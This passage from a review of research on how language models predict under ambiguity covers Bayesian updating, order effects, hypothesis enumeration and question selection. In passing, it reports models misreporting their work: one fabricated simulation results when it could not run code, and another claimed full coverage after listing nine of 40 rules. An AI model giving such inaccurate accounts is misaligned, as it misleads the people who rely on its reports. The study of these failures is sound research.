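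For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the cases allowed such a guaranteed loss when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Lei and Cooper found a similar trade-off. Joint answers form a more coherent curve, but separate answers stay closer to the observations and reflect more of the ambiguity. Separate answers are probably better for choosing where to measure next.

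### Hints about the function family

Lei and Cooper also tested how much a description of the function changes the predictions when the observations stay the same. Their prompts ranged from stating that the family was unknown to giving the exact formula and parameters. Intermediate prompts described the function only as nonlinear or named its family, sometimes with a hint about its shape. One prompt named the wrong family.

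They then fitted a straight line, a parabola, a sine wave and a bell curve to the model's predictions and chose the curve with the lowest score. The score included a penalty for extra parameters, so that a flexible curve wouldn't be chosen merely because it followed small errors. Correct descriptions helped the model produce the right kind of curve, and wrong ones could systematically bias its predictions.

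A model can follow a wrong hint without making a reasoning error. If both families fit the observations, the data give no reason to distrust the prompt, and a reasoner who considers the prompt reliable should use it. The variable names in Ma and colleagues' experiments worked in much the same way. Following a hint becomes a problem when the model continues to do so after the observations have ruled the hint out.

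The named family also affected predictions far from the data. Lei and Cooper gave the model two observations between −5 and 5, named the family, and asked for values at inputs as large as 10,000. For three bell curves, the model predicted values close to zero, and for three straight lines, it broadly continued the trend.

Asking the model to name the kind of function is a less reliable way to discover its assumptions than examining its numerical predictions. When Lei and Cooper asked for a verbal label, the answer sometimes contradicted those predictions. In one case the predictions formed a roughly straight, rising line, but the model called the pattern "unclear". In another, it described an increasing pattern as decreasing.

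Training can change these assumptions too. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 models on smooth curves by adjusting a small set of added parameters. Afterwards, the models' predictions fitted smooth functions much better. The study measured only single predictions, so it doesn't show whether the models' uncertainty also improved.

### Confidence as observations accumulate

In another experiment, Lei and Cooper revealed 20 observations one at a time and asked for separate predictions at all 41 inputs after each step. They used 10 functions from each of six families and showed each function's observations in five different orders, for a total of 300 runs. At each step, they recorded accuracy and the average token confidence over the 41 inputs.

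Three of the orders contained the same 20 points, arranged with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or at random. A point counted as informative if it would greatly narrow the forecasts of a Gaussian process. In the other two, Lei and Cooper replaced the observation at step 11 or step 19 with a false one. They placed the false observation where the Gaussian process was most certain and set its value at least 1.2 units from the forecast.

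Confidence often fell before recovering. Lei and Cooper call its lowest point the "confidence valley". This valley came earlier when the most informative evidence came first. A false observation caused a sudden drop in accuracy.

The fall in confidence can be rational. A model with a strong prior for straight lines should be very confident after two points, less confident when a third point misses the line, and more confident again once further points establish the curve. The Gaussian process that Lei and Cooper used as a control can't show whether the model's dip was a mistake, because its uncertainty could never increase as points were added. A better control would start with a strong prior for simple functions and update it by Bayes' rule.

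For noise-free data, a forecast that follows Bayes' rule depends only on which observations have arrived. The three orders without a false point should therefore lead to identical forecasts after step 20, and any difference would be irrational unless the order itself carried information. Before step 20, the model has received different points in each run, so even an ideal reasoner's confidence could reach its lowest value at different steps. A difference in that timing alone is not evidence of irrational order dependence.

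If an observation is false, there may be no function in the family that fits all the data. An ideal reasoner then has to consider that either a measurement or the assumed family is wrong. How far confidence should fall depends on how likely such mistakes are, which the prompt doesn't specify.

### What shuffling the same examples costs

A cleaner test of order dependence shuffles a fixed set of examples and compares the forecasts. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, did this and measured how much the differences cost. Write "extra loss" for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the model's forecast. They proved that

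average extra loss of a single order = extra loss of the forecast averaged over orders + cost of order dependence,

where the last term is never negative.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 50%, and a model says 60% for one order of the examples and 40% for the reverse. The average is exactly right, so its extra loss is zero. Each single order has an extra loss of

0.5 · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.020,

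which is therefore the cost of order dependence.

Order dependence worsened the log score by widely varying amounts. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders lowered the score only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When the prompts contained a set of documents in arbitrary order, averaging lowered the score by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model whose forecasts depend on order is not exactly Bayesian, but on some tasks this makes very little difference to its average score.

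Much of this dependence on the order of the examples appears to come from how a model encodes the position of each token. When Chlon and colleagues reset the positions at the start of every example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21. But the forecasts also became slightly worse, so the position information was still useful to the model. Small networks they trained without position information gave the same forecast for every order.

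Giving more weight to recent evidence could also produce order effects. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), open models forecast coin flips after seeing earlier results. The rule that best described their updates counts heads and tails but gradually reduces the weight of old flips. After each flip, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. The forecast for heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts.

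With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If each side starts with a count of 1, five heads and five tails in any order give a forecast of 50% for heads. With γ = 0.9, five heads followed by five tails give 38%, and the reverse order gives 62%.

Discounting earlier flips is sensible if the coin might change, and in this experiment it did. The first 50 flips came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. Noise-free observations of a fixed function give no such reason to discount earlier points.

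### Other comparisons with Bayesian forecasts

Nobody appears to have repeated Lei and Cooper's test exactly, but Chlon and colleagues provide the closest independent evidence about uncertainty. They showed Qwen2.5 models input-output pairs from noisy straight lines and compared the variance of the predicted next digit with that of the Bayesian forecast.

| Model | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
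|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In a version with two inputs and 20 examples, the correlations were 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. These results are much more encouraging than those from Lei and Cooper's neutral prompts, but the problem is simpler. For a straight line, Bayesian uncertainty grows steadily with distance from the middle of the known inputs, so a model that is just less sure about distant inputs would do well. Bell curves are harder because they all approach zero far from the peak, so a good forecaster should become more certain there.

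A model's forecasts can also move in the right direction by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a hundred coin flips, one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start and 25 of the flips are heads, the Bayesian forecast for heads on the next flip is 26 ÷ 102, or 25.5%. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. Putting the whole history in a single prompt visibly changed the small models' forecasts but had less effect on the large models.

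In a second task, the models were given a user's film ratings and had to identify which of four types the user belonged to, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore find the right explanation for the data without using it properly to make predictions.

Small samples are particularly difficult. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* had models extend a sequence of coin flips many times, estimated the coin's bias from each continuation, and used the spread of the estimates to measure epistemic uncertainty. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. As the data grew, the spread shrank more slowly for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B than it would for a Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* found a similar problem with ordinary multiple-choice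 questions. When models answered the same question repeatedly, their probabilities drifted during the early answers, although they had received no new information.

Larger models don't always update better. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models assigned probabilities that were more consistent with Bayes' theorem. But in the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the largest model in one family mostly adapted worse than the smaller ones.

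### Letting the model reason

Lei and Cooper required direct numerical answers without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made a large difference. Filbry and colleagues used invented protein classes to test the effect of reasoning. The prompt contained the prior probability of each of eight classes and everything needed to calculate the likelihood of each measurement. The model then had to update its probabilities over six experiments.

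By the end, an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments gave the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points more probability than any model did without reasoning. With reasoning, recent open models calculated almost exact posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner.

In a harder version, the posterior had no closed-form expression. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that a simulation was needed, but sometimes made up the results when it couldn't run code. Given Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

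A model with the same tools could do much of Lei and Cooper's reference calculation itself, by drawing functions from the named family and keeping those that fit. Their results are therefore evidence about quick, direct predictions from older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior and the probabilities of the measurements. When the function is unknown, a model must choose its own assumptions, and it can't check whether they are right by running code.

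Exact Bayesian updating can make a model perform worse if its assumptions are bad. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, but the heuristic ones often performed better on the task. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' own probabilities describe the world poorly.

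### Effects on choosing experiments

Lei and Cooper also used language models in Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new experiment based on the predicted results and their uncertainty. They measured regret, the difference between the best possible result and the best one found so far, and repeated each study ten times.

The first study used the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem. GPT-4o received five starting points, but not the function's name, and chose three more points at each of ten steps. With separate queries, it had lower regret than a Gaussian process. This advantage disappeared on a modified version of the function with the best points moved. For that version, Lei and Cooper chose starting points where the two functions had similar values, so a familiar pattern would be misleading. Separate querying did better than joint querying, and the underdetermination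 warning helped further on the modified function.

This is the most direct evidence that recognising ambiguity improves decisions, but the warning could also have changed the predictions themselves. Comparing results with and without the uncertainty term would show how much of the gain came from uncertainty.

The other two studies were more practical. In one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B tuned ten settings of XGBoost, a program that predicts from tables of data, on a Californian house-price task. In the other, GPT-5.4 chose the thickness and porosity of a battery electrode in a simulation. Each run began with three observations and allowed up to 20 more. The table compares the language models' final regret with that of random choice and three standard methods. SMAC3 predicts results with a collection of decision trees, and TPE models which settings are common among good results and which are common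 among bad ones.

| Method | Tuning | Battery design |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC3 | 0.0043 | 0.0574 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0087 | 0.2718 |
| Language model, separate queries, neutral prompt | 0.0107 | 0.1310 |
| Language model, joint queries, neutral prompt | 0.0108 | – |
| Language model, separate queries with physics advice | – | 0.0500 |
| Random choice | 0.0141 | 0.2696 |
| TPE | 0.0217 | 0.2284 |

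In the tuning study, separate queries reduced regret fastest in the early steps, but after all 20 steps the two query methods differed by only 0.0001, which is too little to favor either. With fewer steps, separate querying would have been the better choice. SMAC3's final regret was less than half the language model's.

In the battery study, the best prompt, which Lei and Cooper call a warning, included the physics advice that lower porosity improves energy density when the battery discharges slowly, and that porosity and transport pathways become more important at high rates. The gain over the neutral prompt is therefore evidence that engineering knowledge helps, but not evidence about ambiguity. The language model also had the variable names and the formula for the score, which the standard methods lacked. With the advice, it found the best of the 200 designs in eight of ten runs, compared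 with six for SMAC3. This difference is too small to establish that the language model was better.

These studies also show why the scale of the uncertainty matters. Lei and Cooper used token uncertainty, which has no units, in place of a standard deviation. An average negative log-probability of 0.5 would add 1.5 to a candidate's score on the Branin function, whose values vary by about 300. In the tuning study, the same 0.5 would be much larger than the differences in prediction error, which were a few hundredths. A model with perfect rank alignment could therefore explore far too little on one problem and far too much on another.

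Asking a model for the value at each point may also make poor use of its prior knowledge. *Bayesian Optimization with Rich Auxiliary Information via LLMs* (2026) compared this with repeatedly asking where the best point is likely to be, before any measurements. On a sample task from a tuning benchmark, the predicted values were very noisy, while the suggested locations clustered near the true optimum and led to substantially lower regret.

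## Asking a model for the alternatives and choosing what to observe next

In Lei and Cooper's tests, a separate program worked out which functions fit the observations, and the language model only predicted values. Asking a model to list those functions tests more directly whether it can identify an underdetermined problem. A scientist can also use the list to look for a measurement that distinguishes between the alternatives.

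### Counting the hypotheses a model finds

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of puzzle small enough for a program to list every answer that fits.

In the first, the model proposes a causal graph, a set of arrows showing which parts of a system affect which others. Each observation records which parts change when someone disturbs one of them. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Then A must act on B and B must act on C, but A may or may not act on C directly, so two graphs fit the observations.

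The second puzzle shows stacks of blocks from above, so you can see which squares are occupied but not how high each stack is. With three occupied squares and a maximum height of three blocks, 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 structures fit the view.

In the third, the model proposes a rule for how a trait in two parents determines the trait in their offspring. The rule is a logical expression with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. Allowing more operators or longer expressions enlarges the set of rules consistent with the data.

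The model usually makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses in the consistent set. Three measures describe the result:

validity = proposals that fit the observations ÷ all proposals,

uniqueness = proposals that differ from every earlier one ÷ all proposals,

recovery = different proposals that fit ÷ hypotheses in the consistent set.

A model that proposes the same correct block structure 27 times would get full marks on a test that requires one correct answer. Its validity is 100%, but its uniqueness and recovery are only 3.7% (1 in 27).

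The table shows recovery on the hardest version of each puzzle, and on two larger versions that Chen and colleagues gave to the three strongest models.

| Model | Causal graphs, 6 parts | Blocks, 27 structures | Logical rules, hardest | Causal, 160 graphs | Blocks, 125 structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
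| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% | 57.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% | – | – |

On the two larger versions, every proposal was valid, so repetition explains all the missing hypotheses. The first five models in the table had their lowest recovery on the logical rules, even though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found every rule in the easiest version. On the hardest version, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 (68% against 65%) but less than a third of GPT-5's recovery, because GPT-4o kept proposing the same few rules. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

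### How much repeated sampling can find

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model which strongly favours a few hypotheses will miss most of a large set. Suppose each proposal is an independent draw, and write p_h for the chance that a draw produces hypothesis h. After N draws, h is still missing with probability (1 − p_h)^N, so

expected number found = the sum over all hypotheses of 1 − (1 − p_h)^N.

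A simple upper bound follows if k of the hypotheses carry nearly all the probability and the others share a small remainder ε. The draws can find at most k favoured hypotheses, and on average only N · ε draws land on any of the others. Therefore

expected number found ≤ k + N · ε.

For example, suppose two samplers draw from the same 100 valid hypotheses, so both have a validity of 100%. The first gives 5 of the hypotheses 99% of the probability, so 100 draws produce at most 5 + 100 · 0.01 = 6 distinct hypotheses on average. The second gives all hypotheses the same chance, so 100 draws produce an average of 100 · (1 − 0.99^100), or about 63. With 300 draws, the averages are at most 8 for the first sampler and about 95 for the second.

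This reasoning applies only if the model can't see its earlier proposals. Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples, but their definitions of the three tasks include the earlier proposals in the model's input, and they later call the standard procedure "memory-based".

The results also show that GPT-5 did not draw its proposals independently. Independent draws find the most hypotheses on average when every hypothesis is equally likely, and even then 27 draws would find only 64% of the 27 block structures on average. GPT-5 found 98.8%, so it must have used the list of earlier proposals to avoid repeating them.

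On the two larger versions, the same limit is about 63%, and five of the six results exceed it. The lower recovery there is therefore not evidence that the models concentrate their probability on a few hypotheses. With the earlier proposals in the prompt, a model that never repeats itself would reach 100%, so these scores measure how well a model searches for new hypotheses while keeping track of a long list.

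In another test, Chen and colleagues let the models make three times as many proposals on the hardest logical rules. Recovery changed little for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but it fell from about 47% to 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra independent draws can't lower the expected number of hypotheses found, so either the fall was due to chance or the longer list of earlier proposals made the task harder. Changing the randomness of the sampling did not reliably improve recovery either.

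High recovery also doesn't imply that a model's confidence is reasonable. A model could list all 27 structures when asked for alternatives, yet assign 99% probability to one of them when asked for a prediction. *HypoSpace* would have to collect both answers to detect this.

### Which missing hypotheses matter

Recovery can count two hypotheses separately even when they make the same predictions, but a forecast depends only on the predictions. The program that compares logical rules treats "x AND y" and "y AND x" as the same rule. It treats "x" and "x AND (x OR y)" as different rules, although these two give the same result for every pair of parents. Missing the longer rule therefore doesn't make a model's prediction of the next offspring any worse.

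There can be many more rules than different sets of predictions. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are only 16 possible functions, and eight of them fit any single observation. In one of the puzzles, 40 logical rules fit a single observation, so they make at most eight different sets of predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the rules and Grok-4 found 22, which could be enough to include every set of predictions. GPT-4o stopped after nine and wrote that it had covered everything.

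A missing alternative can matter more for the causal graphs. The two graphs in the first example make the same predictions whenever someone disturbs only one part, but different predictions if someone disturbs A while holding B fixed, because C then changes only if A acts on it directly. A researcher who has listed only one graph has no reason to run that experiment.

The models mostly missed complicated hypotheses. In the hardest version of the logical puzzle, at least 96% of each model's valid proposals used three operators or fewer, and no model recovered any of the rules with four or five operators. Favoring simple rules is a mistake when the prompt asks for rules that the model has not yet proposed, though it would be reasonable in a forecast, where a prior can give simple rules more weight.

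As a partial remedy, Chen and colleagues asked for hypotheses of each complexity separately, starting with the simplest. This raised recovery of the logical rules for four of the seven models. Claude Opus 4's recovery rose from 17.9% to 25.6%, and Grok-4 found 17.2% of the complicated rules, up from none. But recovery fell by eight to nine percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they proposed fewer simple rules, and from 25.6% to 6.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The method also divided the proposals among complexity levels according to how many valid hypotheses each level contained, which a scientist with a new problem would not know.

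In a small case study, Chen and colleagues used real measurements from yeast in which six related genes had been switched off, each alone and in seven pairs. They classed each result as survival or death and listed all the logical rules that fit. The set of rules shrank as they added results for pairs, and it shrank most when they added the pair of genes that the yeast could survive without separately but not together.

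GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every remaining hypothesis, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 85.7% of them. The other three models proposed none that fit. All the percentages are multiples of one seventh, so the set apparently contained only seven hypotheses, and the difference between 85.7% and 100% is one hypothesis in one problem.

### Whether models find the simplest explanation

*HypoSpace* gives equal credit to every hypothesis that fits, but scientists usually prefer simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find simple explanations. They built hierarchies of invented categories, hid some of the facts, and asked models to infer the missing facts that would explain a set of observations.

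In the easiest case, the prompt states that Amy, Jerry and Pamela belong to a category called dalpists and that all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy, but a model could instead repeat the three observations as separate hypotheses. Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains everything, and strongly correct only if it matches the simplest explanation. They also score quality by how many observations each hypothesis helps to explain, compared with the simplest explanation. Here the simplest explanation accounts for three observations and each repeated observation accounts for one, so repeating them scores one third.

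With a single missing fact and the smallest trees, all five models in the main comparison scored above 80% by both standards. Harder problems had several missing facts that are needed together, unlike the rival alternatives in *HypoSpace*. When the trees grew from one level to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. On four-level trees, all five models explained everything in at least 20% of cases but almost never found the simplest explanation.

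GPT-5.4 and o3 did much better. On small trees, their answers nearly always explained the observations but matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often. This gap remained on larger trees.

This need not conflict with the preference for simple rules in *HypoSpace*, because the two studies measure simplicity differently. *HypoSpace* counts the operators in one rule, while the other study measures how much each hypothesis explains. Repeating three observations gives a poor explanation, even though each is a simple sentence, because they don't predict whether a fourth dalpist will be rainy.

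The observations don't prove that the simplest explanation is true, since perhaps only those three dalpists are rainy. The scoring works because Sun and Saparov generated the problems from the simple explanation. Their quality score also agreed with people's judgements in 79% of cases, compared with a third for random choice.

### Asking the question that separates the candidates

If a model can propose several hypotheses, an algorithm can use their disagreements to choose what to observe next. Chan and Cotterell do this for people who know what a program should do but can't write it. For example, a spreadsheet user may know how every name in a column should look after reformatting. The user supplies one or two examples, then gives the correct output for further inputs that the algorithm chooses.

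It works in six steps:

1. Generate 64 plausible inputs on which to compare programs.
2. Show a language model the known examples, sample 64 programs from it, and discard those that get any example wrong.
3. Put programs that give the same outputs on all 64 inputs into one class, and add up their weights.
4. Stop if one class has more than half of the total weight, and return a program from it.
5. Otherwise, ask the user for the correct output on the input whose answer is expected to be most informative.
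6. Discard the programs that the answer contradicts, sample new ones if too few remain, and return to step 4.

For programs without randomness, the expected information from an answer is the entropy of the outputs that the remaining programs predict. With equal weights, the four rules from the first section give two different values at x = −1, each with probability one half, so the answer provides one bit. At x = 2 they give four different values, so the answer provides two bits and identifies the rule. The answer at x = 3 also provides two bits. The variance there is 12 times as large as at x = 2, but this doesn't matter if the aim is only to find out which rule is true.

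The weights prevent the algorithm from counting evidence twice. Its prior is the probability that the language model gives each program after seeing only the initial examples. When the algorithm samples new programs later, the prompt also contains the user's answers, which makes some programs more likely to appear. Each program that fits therefore gets the weight

prior probability ÷ probability under the current prompt.

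Suppose program A has a prior probability of 0.02 and program B 0.01, and the current prompt raises A to 0.10 but leaves B at 0.01. A now appears ten times as often as B, but each copy of A has a weight of 0.2, while each copy of B has a weight of 1. A's total weight is therefore twice B's, as in the prior.

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. If the remaining programs give no output a probability above one half, any answer removes at least half of the weight, so the share of the true program's class at least doubles. More generally, suppose every answer provides at least γ bits, and the true class starts with a share p of at most one half. Then

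number of questions ≤ (1 ÷ γ) · log₂(1 ÷ (2p)) + 1, rounded down.

With p = 1/64 and one bit per answer, the algorithm stops after at most six questions. It returns a wrong class only if that class started with more weight than the true one and is consistent with every answer.

### Results on hidden programs

CodeARC is a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, each 2 to 74 lines long, with names that don't reveal their purpose. Its standard method uses a language model as an agent that chooses its own questions, writes a program, and decides when to stop. Chan and Cotterell compared their algorithm with this agent on six open models, with a limit of 30 examples per function. The agent could have two programs checked, while the algorithm submitted only one. In each pair of figures below, the agent comes first.

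| Model | Correct, starting with 1 example | Average examples used | Correct, starting with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% → 16.6% | 19.0 → 15.8 | 12.5% → 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% → 21.2% | 16.6 → 12.9 | 14.2% → 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% → 22.9% | 19.5 → 9.0 | 15.6% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% → 33.4% | 11.1 → 10.8 | 29.9% → 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% → 24.0% | 13.3 → 5.9 | 11.3% → 33.2% |
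| Ministral 8B | 23.9% → 17.0% | 16.2 → 13.5 | 26.4% → 22.6% |

The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 with ten initial examples. Ministral 8B was the exception, with lower accuracy in both settings. Even for this model, asking questions was more accurate than returning the initial majority program, which was correct 13.6% of the time. That suggests the problem was the programs it sampled.

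Runs that returned a program used fewer than three examples on average, including the first one. The averages in the table are much higher because they include runs in which no sampled program fit the examples, and those runs seem to count as using all 30. A lower average therefore mostly means that fewer runs failed in this way.

Asking questions mattered more than choosing the most informative ones. Random questions guaranteed about half as much information and required roughly one more example per run, but accuracy was similar. For five of the six models, the full algorithm was significantly more accurate than sampling 112 programs and returning the most common kind without asking any questions.

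The comparison slightly favoured the algorithm because the 64 inputs for comparing programs came from a prompt with ten examples, even when the algorithm started with one. Limiting that prompt to the visible example changed accuracy by at most two points for five of the models, but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 34% to 28%, which removed most of its advantage over the agent.

### When the majority is usually wrong

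If the true programs were random draws from the language model's prior, the final weight of the winning class would equal its probability of being right. Dawid's theorem gives the same kind of guarantee, and both fail when the prior doesn't match the tasks. Chan and Cotterell compared the initial weight of the largest class with how often that class was the true one. For all six models, it was right far less often than its weight implied.

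The final results show the same overconfidence. With one initial example, 34% to 63% of all runs stopped with a majority for a wrong program. Among the runs that reached a majority, 28% to 48% returned a correct program, depending on the model, even though the winning class always had more than half of the weight.

Part of this gap comes from strict grading. The algorithm compares programs on 64 inputs, while the benchmark searches for any input on which the returned program fails. When Chan and Cotterell compared programs on more inputs, fewer runs settled on the true class, but those that did were more often correct. They also note that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the prior might be better calibrated for real users.

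Overconfidence prevents the algorithm from asking useful questions. Suppose 20 of the 64 sampled programs fit the first example, and 11 of those 20 behave alike. Their class has 55% of the weight, which is above the stopping threshold, so the algorithm stops without asking anything. If all 20 behaved alike, raising the threshold wouldn't help, because every question would have zero expected information gain.

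Agreement among a sample of programs also doesn't give the guarantee that agreement among all programs consistent with the data can give. A program with a 1% chance of being drawn each time will be missing from 64 independent draws 53% of the time, and nothing in the sample will show that it is missing. Increasing the sample to 256 programs raised accuracy, and the gains had not levelled off at that size.

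Checking the weights against outcomes can reveal this problem. If majorities with 60% of the weight are right only 30% of the time, the sample is missing too many alternatives or giving them too little weight. When a language model supplies the hypotheses, the two standards depend on each other, because a user needs evidence of calibration before relying on a sampled version of the consistent set.

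### Revising hypotheses as evidence arrives

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use a related method called sequential Monte Carlo. Each hypothesis is a short English description and a Python program that implements it. After every new observation, GPT-4 looks at all the earlier hypotheses and proposes revised ones. The method then weights the hypotheses by their prior and their fit to the data, and resamples them, so that poor ones tend to be dropped and good ones duplicated.

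Chan and Cotterell's algorithm discards a program after one wrong output. Piriyakulkij and colleagues allow for an occasional false observation, so a hypothesis that doesn't match an observation can be kept at a lower weight. They also choose the prior themselves, while Chan and Cotterell take it from the language model.

Their priors all favour short descriptions, but by very different amounts. Suppose two hypotheses fit the data equally well, one five words long and the other ten. For number concepts, the prior falls by a factor of e with each extra word, so the shorter hypothesis gets 99.3% of the weight. In a game about arrangements of coloured shapes, the prior is inversely proportional to the square of the word count, so the shorter hypothesis gets 80%. For rules about lists, the prior is inversely proportional to length, so it gets 67% if length is counted in words. The evidence is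 the same in all three cases, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the researchers' choice of prior.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues wanted to explain how people learn, so they mostly compared their model with human answers. On 250 rules for transforming lists, the model made five proposals per step and matched average human accuracy more closely than an earlier specialised system that searched up to 500,000 programs.

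The model also reproduced a human bias. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. An exact Bayesian reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order. A method that keeps only a few hypotheses can drop "multiples of three" early and then fail to propose it again. Reproducing this bias is a success for a theory of human learning, but it makes the method less suitable as a standard for judging another model's confidence.

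More computation had a similar effect in the game with coloured shapes. The model chose seven experiments by their expected information gain and then predicted which new arrangements followed a hidden rule. As computation increased, its agreement with people improved at first but eventually declined.

A shopping task tested ways of choosing questions, without a comparison to people. An assistant asked a customer questions to find which product on a fixed list the customer preferred. It found the preferred product more often when it selected questions by expected information gain than when a language model was prompted to choose them, even if the prompt asked the model to think first. The list was complete from the start, so it always included the right product, whereas Chan and Cotterell's samples can omit the right program. The assistant still relied on a language model to judge how well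 each answer fitted each product, so an overconfident judgement could rule out the right product.
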